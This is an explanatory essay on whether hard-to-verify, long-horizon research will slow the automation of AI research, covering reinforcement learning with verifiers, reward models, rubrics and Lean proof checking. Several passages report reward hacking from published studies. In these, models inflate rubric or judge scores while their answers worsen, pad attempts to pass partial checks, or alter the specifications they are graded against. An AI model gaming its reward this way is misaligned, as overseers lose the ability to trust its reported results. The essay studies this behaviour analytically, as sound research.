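# Hard-to-verify, long-horizon scientific work as a limit on automating AI research

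## The claim, and how AI systems learn from checkable results

AI systems have improved fastest at work that a computer can check. Software can verify a proof or run tests on a program, so a developer can let a model practise on such problems millions of times without anyone reading the answers. Much scientific work cannot be checked this way. It may take years to learn whether a research question was worth asking, and even then competent people may disagree. Some forecasters therefore think AI systems will learn this work later than mathematics and programming, and that the delay could slow the automation of AI research, which depends partly on choosing good questions.

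Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, voiced a version of this doubt in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do the digital work people do. He gave a 90% chance that they will arrive within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to possible upheavals, such as turmoil inside several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The rest, his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty", concerned tasks that nobody can readily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR (the gene-editing method), or writing a novel.

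That puts the doubt at about five percentage points, though Amodei was speaking off the cuff, so the figure is not very reliable. He was almost certain that a reliable path to such tasks exists. He also had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that the whole "country" would arrive in one to three years.

Amodei's confidence rests on transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. He said he already saw substantial transfer from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them. He gave an analogy but no measurements. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of internet text and began to generalise. As developers extend the newer style of training from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, Amodei expects it to generalise too. If he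 is wrong, he expects AI to do everything verifiable but only part of the rest.

Patel objected that stressing verification suggests a lack of belief in generalisation. People improve at tasks both with and without clear measures of success, he argued, so a learner that generalised as people do would improve at both too. He pressed the point on software engineering, where Amodei was most confident, because the job includes writing that no test suite can grade. Amodei replied that memos about a grand vision are the company's work, but conceded that design documents are part of the engineer's job and said the models were already close.

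Patel's objection works against the view that transfer is complete, but it is weaker against Amodei's position, since partial transfer would produce the pattern he described, with fast gains where checks exist and slower gains elsewhere. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz mostly sided with Amodei in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He thinks models often work well outside the tasks they trained on, though less well than on those tasks, and that more work turns out to be verifiable once someone splits it into parts. The interview did not settle how much less well they work, which is an empirical question.

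Amodei was speaking of AI capability in general. Novels and Mars missions could stay beyond AI systems for decades without slowing AI research at all, so his doubt implies a limit on automating AI research only under further assumptions. One is that a large part of AI research is hard to verify. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) partly supports this. It divides AI development into engineering and research, and places the remaining human advantage in research taste, which covers choosing problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and seeing when an approach is a dead end. A second assumption is that progress depends heavily on the hard-to-verify part. Anthropic doubts this, because in its account most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The argument also assumes that human researchers cannot supply the missing judgement fast enough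 while AI systems do everything else, and that AI systems will not acquire it through transfer from tasks with checkable results.

Many people accept all of this without spelling it out. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, Benjamin Todd (2026) says the most common argument he hears against imminent superintelligence is that AI progress is limited to verifiable tasks. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026), researchers usually frame the argument in terms of taste. They hold that only time and real-world impact can show whether a research idea is good, and that no clever proxy can replace them. They conclude that an AI system able to work as a research intern must be further off.

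### Learning from a test suite

The technique behind the argument is reinforcement learning. A model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that puts a list of dates, in mixed formats, into chronological order. Someone prepares twenty tests, each a list of dates with its correct ordering. The model produces text piece by piece with some randomness, so it can write 16 different functions for the same task. A short program then scores them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a teaching text, includes a minimal scorer that saves the model's code in a temporary folder, runs the tests with a limit of three seconds, and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

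The scores now have to change the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out one widely known method, which compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (score of the attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 functions pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing function has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the passing functions' text more probable and the failing functions' text less probable. Two further terms in the full formula limit the size of any single change and penalise the model for drifting far from a recent copy of itself. If all 16 functions fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

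DeepSeek ran this loop on an experimental model, R1-Zero, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, for 10,400 steps. That comes to about 5.3 million scored attempts, far more than any panel of experts could read. The score depended on the final answer and on whether the response followed a required layout, not on the reasoning. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to write much longer solutions in which it checked and revised its own steps, although nobody had shown it how. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) described training against automatically verifiable rewards as the major new stage that developers added to language-model training that year.

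### Verifiers and reward models

The test suite in the example is a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Answer keys and proof checkers are verifiers too, and they vary in how many errors they catch. The date function might pass all twenty tests and still mishandle 29 February, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), from researchers at UC Berkeley and AWS AI Labs, addresses this gap with a program verifier, which decides whether code meets a formal specification on every input. The researchers still had to add an audit that rejects any attempt that alters the specification or assumes what it was meant to prove. A person also has to write the specification, and if it is wrong, the verifier will approve a program that has the same mistake.

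Many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no verifier. For these, developers usually collect pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair people prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. Its prediction serves as the score. A test suite runs a function and checks the result, while a reward model estimates how much a judge would like an answer, so an answer can score well by resembling good work. Raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and long training tends to produce it.

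DeepSeek used both kinds of score. For mathematics, code and logic, it used fixed rules. For helpfulness on general requests, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, which another of its own models judged in place of humans. The last stage of training ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used these preference scores only in the final 400 because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

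*DeepSeek-R1* also reports disappointing results in two areas. Software engineering improved little because its tests took too long to run for large-scale reinforcement learning to be practical. Writing lacked a dependable score. DeepSeek expected to fix the slow tests with better engineering, such as running evaluations in parallel with training, and called the missing score an open challenge. The forecast about software has held up well, and slow checks, at least those that take minutes, have proved much easier to overcome than unreliable ones. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores on SWE-bench, a standard test of repairing real software, within two years.

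A rubric is a list of written criteria that falls between a test suite and a reward model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses the term "semi-verifiable" for rubric-based rewards. A judging model answers yes or no to each criterion, and the score is a weighted sum of the answers, with negative weights for faults. Breaking a vague question into narrow ones makes each verdict easier, but whoever writes the criteria has to know what good work looks like.

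### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned these observations into a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). Some tasks, he points out, are far easier to check than to do. A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. His "verifier's law" holds that a task becomes easier to train AI on in proportion to its verifiability, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

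1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. The score is graded, so that it ranks solutions by how good they are.

The date-sorting task fully meets the first three. It meets the fourth to the extent that the tests are thorough, and the fifth if the scorer counts the tests passed. Preparation can also make a task easier to verify. Once someone has written an answer key or a good set of tests, anyone can check a thousand attempts with almost no effort.

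Karpathy framed a similar idea in November 2025 as whether a model can practise. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start afresh; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. The last two overlap with Wei's list, but resettability adds a condition on the world in which the attempt takes place. For example, a model can restart a coding exercise from the same files each time, but a space agency cannot undo a launch.

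Wei's "law" is a generalisation from experience. His main evidence is that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This is true, but it weakens his case, because the historical record then contains a good deal of evidence about checkable tasks and very little about how fast models improved at anything else. The word "proportional" is also imprecise, since verifiability has no unit. Factoring very large numbers shows why the qualification "possible to solve" matters. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying, but a wrong guess gives no information about how to improve it, so practice may not help.

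Parts of the rule have firmer support. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people disagree about the right answer, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate across the task. If one judge accepts an answer and another rejects it, any fixed verdict contradicts one of them. This result bears on Wei's first property, but it limits only the verifier's accuracy and doesn't give a rate at which learning slows. Experimental evidence supports the use of graded scores. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, a reward for the weighted share of proof steps completed outperformed a pass-or-fail reward under otherwise identical settings.

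Verifiability also depends on who is attempting the task. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* asked 12 models, spanning three years of releases, to reproduce a 2018 AI safety experiment, and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a check could not have distinguished better ones from worse ones, and an observer in 2023 might have concluded that the task was unverifiable. This shows that the lack of a usable check can result from weak attempts. However, the experiment covered only one coding-heavy task, with three attempts per model, so it cannot show that research taste will follow the same pattern.

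### Long tasks and tasks that are hard to check

All of Amodei's examples take a long time to do and are hard to judge, but a task can have either property without the other. A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps over days, months or years. A task is hard to verify if its result is slow, expensive or noisy to judge, or if competent judges disagree about it.

| | Quick and reliable to check | Slow, costly or disputed to check |
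|---|---|---|
| **Short to attempt** | Solving a Sudoku puzzle | Proposing a new diet |
| **Long to attempt** | Writing a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Planning a mission to Mars |

Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether the advice benefits the general population. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is the reverse, because a proof is slow to find and quick to check. It had been open since 1859 when Claude, Anthropic's model, and Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Neither version needs a person to judge whether the argument is sound.

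Wei's own example of long but checkable work, a website like Instagram, is less clear-cut. Such a site takes a team of engineers years to build, and he says any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but it takes longer to find out whether the site leaks private data or fails with a hundred million users. Large projects often have a visible result that is easy to check and other qualities that are not, so a task may belong in two cells of the table at once.

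The two properties also cause different problems in training. When a task is long but can be checked reliably, each attempt takes a lot of computing power, and a single score has to cover a great many decisions. Attempts at a short, hard-to-check task take little computing power, but nobody can score them well. More computing power directly helps with running long attempts, but it does not provide a way to check the answer to a question such as which diet is healthy.

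The best-known measure of AI progress is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic reports that its own models' time horizon on software tasks was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Software is mostly checkable work, so this steep rise is movement down the left-hand column of the table. Progress in the right-hand column needs separate measurements, which are harder to make because, as with training, somebody has to decide which answers were good.

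## Why a weak or late success signal slows learning, and what can replace it

Reinforcement learning depends on telling better attempts from worse ones, so anything that hides the difference slows learning. Success may be too rare to show up at all, or the judge may make random errors. The verdict may come so late that nobody can tell which decisions mattered, or the judge may consistently favor the wrong thing. More computing power helps with rare successes and random errors, and to some extent with delay, but it makes matters worse when the judge favors the wrong thing.

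### Rare success

Suppose 1% of attempts at a task succeed, and training compares eight attempts at a time. The chance that all eight fail is 0.99^8, or about 92%, and the model learns nothing from such a group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule: if each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^G. About one group in 13 contains a success when the success rate is 1%, but only about one in 1,250 does when the rate is one in ten thousand. Groups with no success take as much compute to run as the others.

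A model learns most from tasks of middling difficulty, because tasks it always solves are as uninformative as tasks it never solves. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that when a model succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time, at least 83% of groups of attempts contain both a success and a failure.

Failed attempts can differ a good deal and still get the same score. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failures at one problem. Four attempts used up their text allowance without running any code, and a fifth ran out after one failed call to the code interpreter. The other three ran code up to the turn limit and settled on a program with a design flaw. A teacher could have said something useful about each, but under pass-or-fail scoring all eight get zero, and standard practice is to discard the group.

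*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance during training. The correlation probably overstates the harm these failures do, since a weaker model fails more often whatever made it weak.

One remedy is to start the model partway through a solution. On a set of hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained the ordinary way found a correct answer within 16 tries only about 35% of the time. The researchers gave the model the opening of a known solution and let it finish. The more they gave it, the more often it succeeded, so they could make many problems that had been too hard easy enough for the model to learn from. The method requires problems that someone has already solved, but a developer can train on those and hope that the skill carries over to unsolved ones.

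### Random errors

Now suppose that successes are common but the judge is unreliable. It gives the right verdict with probability p on good and bad answers alike, and its errors are independent. A good answer then passes with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, a difference of 2p − 1. A perfect judge would give a difference of 1, so a judge that is right 60% of the time leaves a fifth of the signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a more general version of this difference, the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass.

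The precision of an average grows only with the square root of the number of samples, so a signal one fifth as strong takes 25 times as many samples to detect:

samples needed, relative to a perfect judge = 1 ÷ (2p − 1)²

| Judge's accuracy | Remaining signal | Samples needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 |
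| 55% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

These figures assume that about half of the attempts are good. If successes are also rare, the same judge does much worse. Suppose 1 attempt in 100 is good and the judge is right 90% of the time. Out of every 1,000 attempts, it will pass 9 good ones and 99 bad ones, so only one in twelve of the answers it passes is good. Learning then takes roughly 15 times as many samples as it would with a perfect judge, up from 1.6 times when half the attempts are good. Research may well have both problems, since few ideas work and reviewers often disagree about them.

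Experiments partly support this picture. *Rate or Fate?* added artificial errors to the scoring of programming tasks and found that the errors mainly slowed learning, as long as good answers passed more often than bad ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports consistent results. By contrast, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that with half of the training labels wrong, accuracy on a mathematics contest showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean labels kept improving. Five newer training algorithms did no better on the noisy labels than the standard one.

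The type of error may explain some of the disagreement. A wrong entry in an answer key distorts the grading of every attempt at that question in the same way, so more attempts do not cancel out the error. AI judges have a similar fault. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that their errors depend on things like answer order and prompt wording, so they are not uniform or independent. A factor of 25 is therefore close to the best case for a judge that is right 60% of the time.

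### Late verdicts

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions and receives one score at the end, which is low because of a wrong assumption in the twelfth action. Training then makes all 300 actions less likely, including the sound ones. Sound actions also appear in successful attempts, so the undeserved penalties tend to cancel out over many attempts, but more attempts take more computing power. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame.

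The extra computing power this takes is hard to estimate in general. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, one source of noise in the training signal grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a 300-step task would have about ten times as much as a 30-step task. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the build-up to a random walk and adds that a reward at the end makes it worse, because the same uncertain outcome multiplies every step. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that length alone does not give a universal multiplier. The noise also depends on how the actions relate to one another and on what the training method compares them with.

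Longer tasks also succeed less often. If a task has 100 necessary steps and each goes right 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 37% of the time. If each goes right 95% of the time, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. With 1,000 steps at 99%, about one attempt in 23,000 succeeds. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) analyses this exponential drop in success and a partial remedy. A second model is trained to estimate, midway through an attempt, how likely the attempt is to succeed. Training can then use the change in that estimate from one point to the next instead of waiting for the end. This helps only if the estimates are accurate, and a new kind of research project may have few finished examples for the second model to learn from.

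Late scores also make training take longer, even if the task itself is short. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run made 10,400 successive updates to the model. The attempts within one update can run side by side, but the next update has to wait for their scores. If each round of scores took a day to arrive, the same run would last 28 years, or more than 860 years if each round took a month. Developers could make fewer, larger updates, but training would still be far slower than the training that worked for mathematics.

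Setting a deadline for each attempt can shorten the wait for a success signal, but it can also distort the signal. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to repair scientific software, including a plasma simulator and a model of ocean chemistry. A verifier compiled each repair, ran the simulation and scored the result, but only at the end of an attempt, which could take tens of turns. Many attempts ran out of budget before finishing, and these initially counted as failures. The model's reward rose for a while and then fell below its starting level, and the amount of text it wrote per turn shrank by more than two-thirds. The hardest repairs often took the longest, so training had discouraged the model from working on them at length.

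The researchers then stopped the training from penalising the text of attempts that had run out of budget. After 30 training steps, the average score on held-out repairs rose from 0.357 to 0.857 for the plasma simulator and from 0.286 to 0.571 for the ocean model. The tasks were fairly easy in that the instructions named the faulty line, and the held-out repairs came from the same two programs as the training repairs. The same mistake could easily recur in research, because a project that has not succeeded yet looks the same at the deadline as one that never will. Scoring both zero favours short projects.

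### Systematic errors

Suppose a judge adds 10 points to any research proposal that cites a lot of papers. One proposal deserves 70 points and cites few papers. Another deserves 65 and cites many, so the judge gives it 75 on average. The judge's scores are noisy, so scoring each proposal once might still rank the better one higher. Averaging a thousand scores for each almost certainly will not, because averaging reduces the noise but not the 10-point bias.

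A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well training will go. If the answers it misjudges share a feature that the model can learn to produce, training makes those answers more common, and a judge that is right about 90% of the model's current answers may be wrong about nearly all of its later ones. A judge that is right only 60% of the time, with no pattern in its errors, would be much slower to learn from but safer.

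Reward hacking is hard to see in practice because an AI judge has several biases at once and nobody knows the true score. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge. They could then track how its score diverged from the unbiased one, identify when reward hacking began, and compare how easily a model discovers each bias and how readily it exploits it.

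### What can stand in for a verifier

Developers have several substitutes for a verifier, each of which turns some kind of judgement into a number. A reward model gives each answer a score, and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, people are predicted to prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. The reward model can then score new answers in a fraction of a second, which solves the problem of delay. But it can only be as good as the choices it learned from. People comparing two research proposals may not know which would have worked, so a reward model trained on their choices will learn which proposals look promising.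 *RubricArmor* (2026) also describes earlier research which found that raising a reward model's score beyond a certain point lowers the score from a more reliable reward model.

For rubrics, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a common formula:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a rubric for research proposals gives 3 points for a testable prediction, 2 for saying what result would refute the idea and 1 for an estimate of the cost. A proposal with only a testable prediction and a cost estimate scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. The rubric gives partial credit and makes it easier to see why a proposal scored as it did.

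Rubrics can fail because the judge ticks a criterion that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. A stronger judge helps only with the first problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training a model on medical questions with a strong judge applying the rubric raised its rubric score but apparently made its answers worse. Frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when they judged overall quality without it.

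*Rubric Dropout* tries to make reward hacking harder by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different model family also grades the answers, and a growing gap between the two judges' scores can signal reward hacking. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Neither method guarantees that the final rubric captures what matters, and *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its stronger judge is not ground truth.

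If a task has some checkable parts, developers can give credit for each one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a model on long command-line tasks, some of which took more than 300 actions. Many tasks were too hard for the model to complete, so a pass-or-fail score would have given nearly every attempt zero. The researchers instead divided the number of checks passed by 20, so an attempt that passed seven checks earned 0.35 even if it failed the task as a whole. They used the number of checks passed rather than the percentage because harder tasks had more checks, and passing 10 out of 20 usually took more work than passing 2 out of 4.

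A run with pass-or-fail scores reached 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. It never caught up with a version of the model that had only learned to imitate good examples, which scored 49.4%. The main run with partial credit started from that version and reached 64.0%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of partial credit, since the runs also had different starting points and training tasks. In earlier experiments with a smaller model, partial credit led to its own form of reward hacking, in which attempts grew longer and longer as the model tried to pass more checks. Yang and colleagues did not see this runaway growth in the main run, for which they had also removed tasks with leaked tests, shortcuts or weak verifiers.

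The partial-credit score still arrives at the end of the attempt, so it helps more with rare success than with credit assignment. Rewards for intermediate steps address credit assignment directly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, built tasks in which an agent tests a hypothesis against a real dataset. Each task has a hidden map of the steps a sound analysis needs, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking its assumptions, and their required order. In a task with four steps, each step earns 0.2 as soon as the verifier accepts it, and a valid final submission earns another 0.2. After the same initial training, a 14-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 56.3% on a data-science benchmark with step rewards, and 49.5% with one reward for the whole attempt.

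That is a fairly large gain, but someone had to know in advance which steps a sound analysis would contain. A clever analysis that used different steps would receive no reward. Xu and colleagues also say that accepted steps are only a proxy for scientific quality, because they show that the analysis was valid for the task, not that it discovered anything new.

Step rewards can also mislead when there are few attempts, because an action that happened to come before a rare success may get far too much credit. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this made training unstable. The paper's method gives less weight to the estimate for an action when little evidence supports it, which raised a small model's success rates by 5.2 and 7.3 percentage points on two benchmarks.

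### Does training on checkable tasks improve other work?

These substitutes would matter little if training on checkable tasks also improved everything else. Amodei is confident largely because he expects this kind of transfer, but most comparisons can't measure it well because they change both the training questions and the source of reward. If one model is trained on mathematics with a verifier and another on conversation with a reward model, nobody can tell which change caused the difference in their results.

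Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Every run used the same training algorithm and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with the known one, or from a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a known answer. Chat requests have no known answer, so they could only be used with the reward model.

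The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems (MATH500) and programming problems (HumanEval), and results on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests. The AlpacaEval figure is the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
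| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the score for open-ended answers from 4.3 to 29.9. This gain was a little under half of that from training on chat with a reward model. It levelled off early, with the score reaching 27.2 after five passes through the prompts and 29.9 after fifteen. More checkable data did not seem to help, since another model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, drawn from the web, scored 30.3.

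Switching to a reward model while keeping the mathematics prompts added 4.4 points on open-ended requests. Then switching the prompts from mathematics to chat added another 26.9 points. A reward model therefore seems to help most when answers to the prompts can differ in ways other than being right or wrong.

Training on chat prompts also improved mathematics. Only 4.4% of the prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet the model trained on them scored within a point of the one trained on mathematics with a verifier. The gap was wider on harder contest problems, where the verifier-trained model got 14.3% correct against 11.7%. One explanation is that both kinds of training mostly drew out abilities the base model already had. A run with only 1,000 chat prompts had already raised the mathematics score to 76.4, which seems like too much to have learned from so few prompts, mostly about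 other subjects. If that explanation is right, the experiment is weaker evidence about whether training can create an ability the model lacks.

Some of the improvement in open-ended answers may also have come from the model learning to give a proper answer at all. On another test of open-ended requests, about a quarter of the base model's responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after training on mathematics. Yin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a Llama model that could already follow instructions. Training it on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training it on chat prompts with a reward model raised the score to 35.1. The Llama model also gained much less in mathematics, so it may have been harder to improve. Still, the jump from 4.3 to 29.9 probably overstates the transfer.

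The overall pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter model. A second AI judge gave lower scores but still rated the chat-trained model well above those trained with a verifier. Both judges were AI systems, though, and a reward model that learned from human preferences has an advantage on a test of which answer a judge prefers. All the models were small by 2026 standards, and each produced a single reply of at most a few thousand words, without tools or extended reasoning, which is very different from months of research. The experiment supports partial transfer between fairly similar short tasks, which is consistent with both Amodei's view and the view that hard-to-verify work will lag behind.

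### Training on stories and research ideas

Two other experiments from 2026 trained models directly on open-ended work. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model to write better short stories without human ratings or a stronger model as a judge. A model can often pick the better of two stories even when it cannot reliably write one that good, and the training relied on this.

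The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. A story's score is the share of comparisons it wins, so a story that beats five of the other seven scores 0.71. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add a new criterion, which gets half the weight, and the earlier criteria share the rest.

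They chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion for longer, stories kept getting better on that criterion but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. A fixed rubric with absolute scores also led to reward hacking. The training score climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version did not consistently improve. Its stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray non-English words.

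The changing rubric worked better than the fixed one. On a test of short fiction, stories from the model trained with the changing rubric beat those of the untrained model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the fixed rubric. Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs, preferred its stories 70.5% of the time. On health advice, the changing rubric improved scores by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. However, on another writing test, one of the three AI judges preferred the new stories in direct comparisons but scored them slightly lower against its own rubric (40.0, down from 40.8).

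The human preferences make this fairly good evidence that a model can improve at a task without a verifier. But the model started out weak, and after training it still lost 72% of the time to a 14-billion-parameter model without this training. The method also needs a judge that can tell better work from worse, and a model that can pick the more engaging story may not be able to pick the research plan that would succeed. Motwani and colleagues suggest extending the method to research by adding criteria one stage at a time, for example first for the sources, then their synthesis, then the final report, but they have not yet tried this.

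*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to research taste. The system takes a problem and a challenge that current methods fail to meet, and writes a research proposal. One agent looks for the shared weakness of existing methods, another searches other fields for a mechanism that might fix it, and a third writes the proposal. Liu and colleagues trained each agent separately, using 14,500 machine-learning papers published from January 2026 onwards. The agents could search only earlier literature, so they had to propose a direction before seeing what the human researchers had done.

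Three equally weighted scores make up 85% of the reward. For the first, an AI judge rates the quality of the output on its own. The second measures how closely the output agrees with the human paper, and the third measures how much their citations overlap. Outputs that fail basic checks, such as having valid citations, get zero on all three. The other 15% of the reward depends on following the required procedure.

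Training raised each agent's own reward by about 10 points, from 56.6 to 66.7 for the first, from 58.8 to 69.5 for the second and from 78.6 to 89.1 for the third. The finished proposals barely improved. Their overall score, an average of novelty and quality, rose from 73.5 to 74.6, while their specificity score fell from 80.6 to 77.9. In a blind comparison covering 50 papers, human annotators preferred the trained system's proposals somewhat more often than the untrained system's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

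A large gain in reward with little gain in the final product is consistent with reward hacking, but it also has more innocent explanations. The agents may have learned skills that matter little once they work together, or the overall score may be too coarse to show the improvement. Two experts' scores for the same proposals correlated only moderately (0.56), so a small real improvement would be hard to detect.

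The reward is also higher for proposals that match what researchers actually did. Liu and colleagues removed the experimental results from the human papers before using them as references, so an agent received the same reward for matching a method that hardly worked as for matching a very successful one. An idea better than the published one would lose points for being different. Nobody carried out any of the proposed research, so it is unknown whether the trained system's ideas would have worked more often.

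## Mathematics: fundamental discovery with a reliable check

Mathematics is a good comparison case because it has some of the hardest problems people have ever worked on, including some that stayed open for more than a century, but a computer can check a finished proof. If AI systems struggle with discovery simply because discovery is hard, they should struggle here too, but in autumn 2026 they solved several of the field's most famous problems.

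### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that decides whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems. A new proof can cite any of them.

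Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of every even number is even. An even number has the form 2k, so they have to supply a whole number m and show that (2k)² = 2m. The right choice is m = 2k², and Lean can confirm the equation from rules of arithmetic it already has. If they chose m = 2k, the two sides would not match and the proof would fail. A long proof consists of a very large number of steps like this one. Most of Lean exists to help people and models write the steps, but a proof counts only if a small central program, the kernel, accepts all of them, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it.

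The kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof.

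Proof checking suits training because it has most of the properties on Wei's list. Mathematicians agree on what a valid proof is, and a computer can check many attempts at once with very few errors. Proof checking also suits a search for the answer to one problem, because a system can make thousands of attempts and keep whichever passes. A method that works on only one problem has little value in ordinary machine learning, but it is enough when the goal is to solve that problem. Wei's example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and scores candidate solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1.

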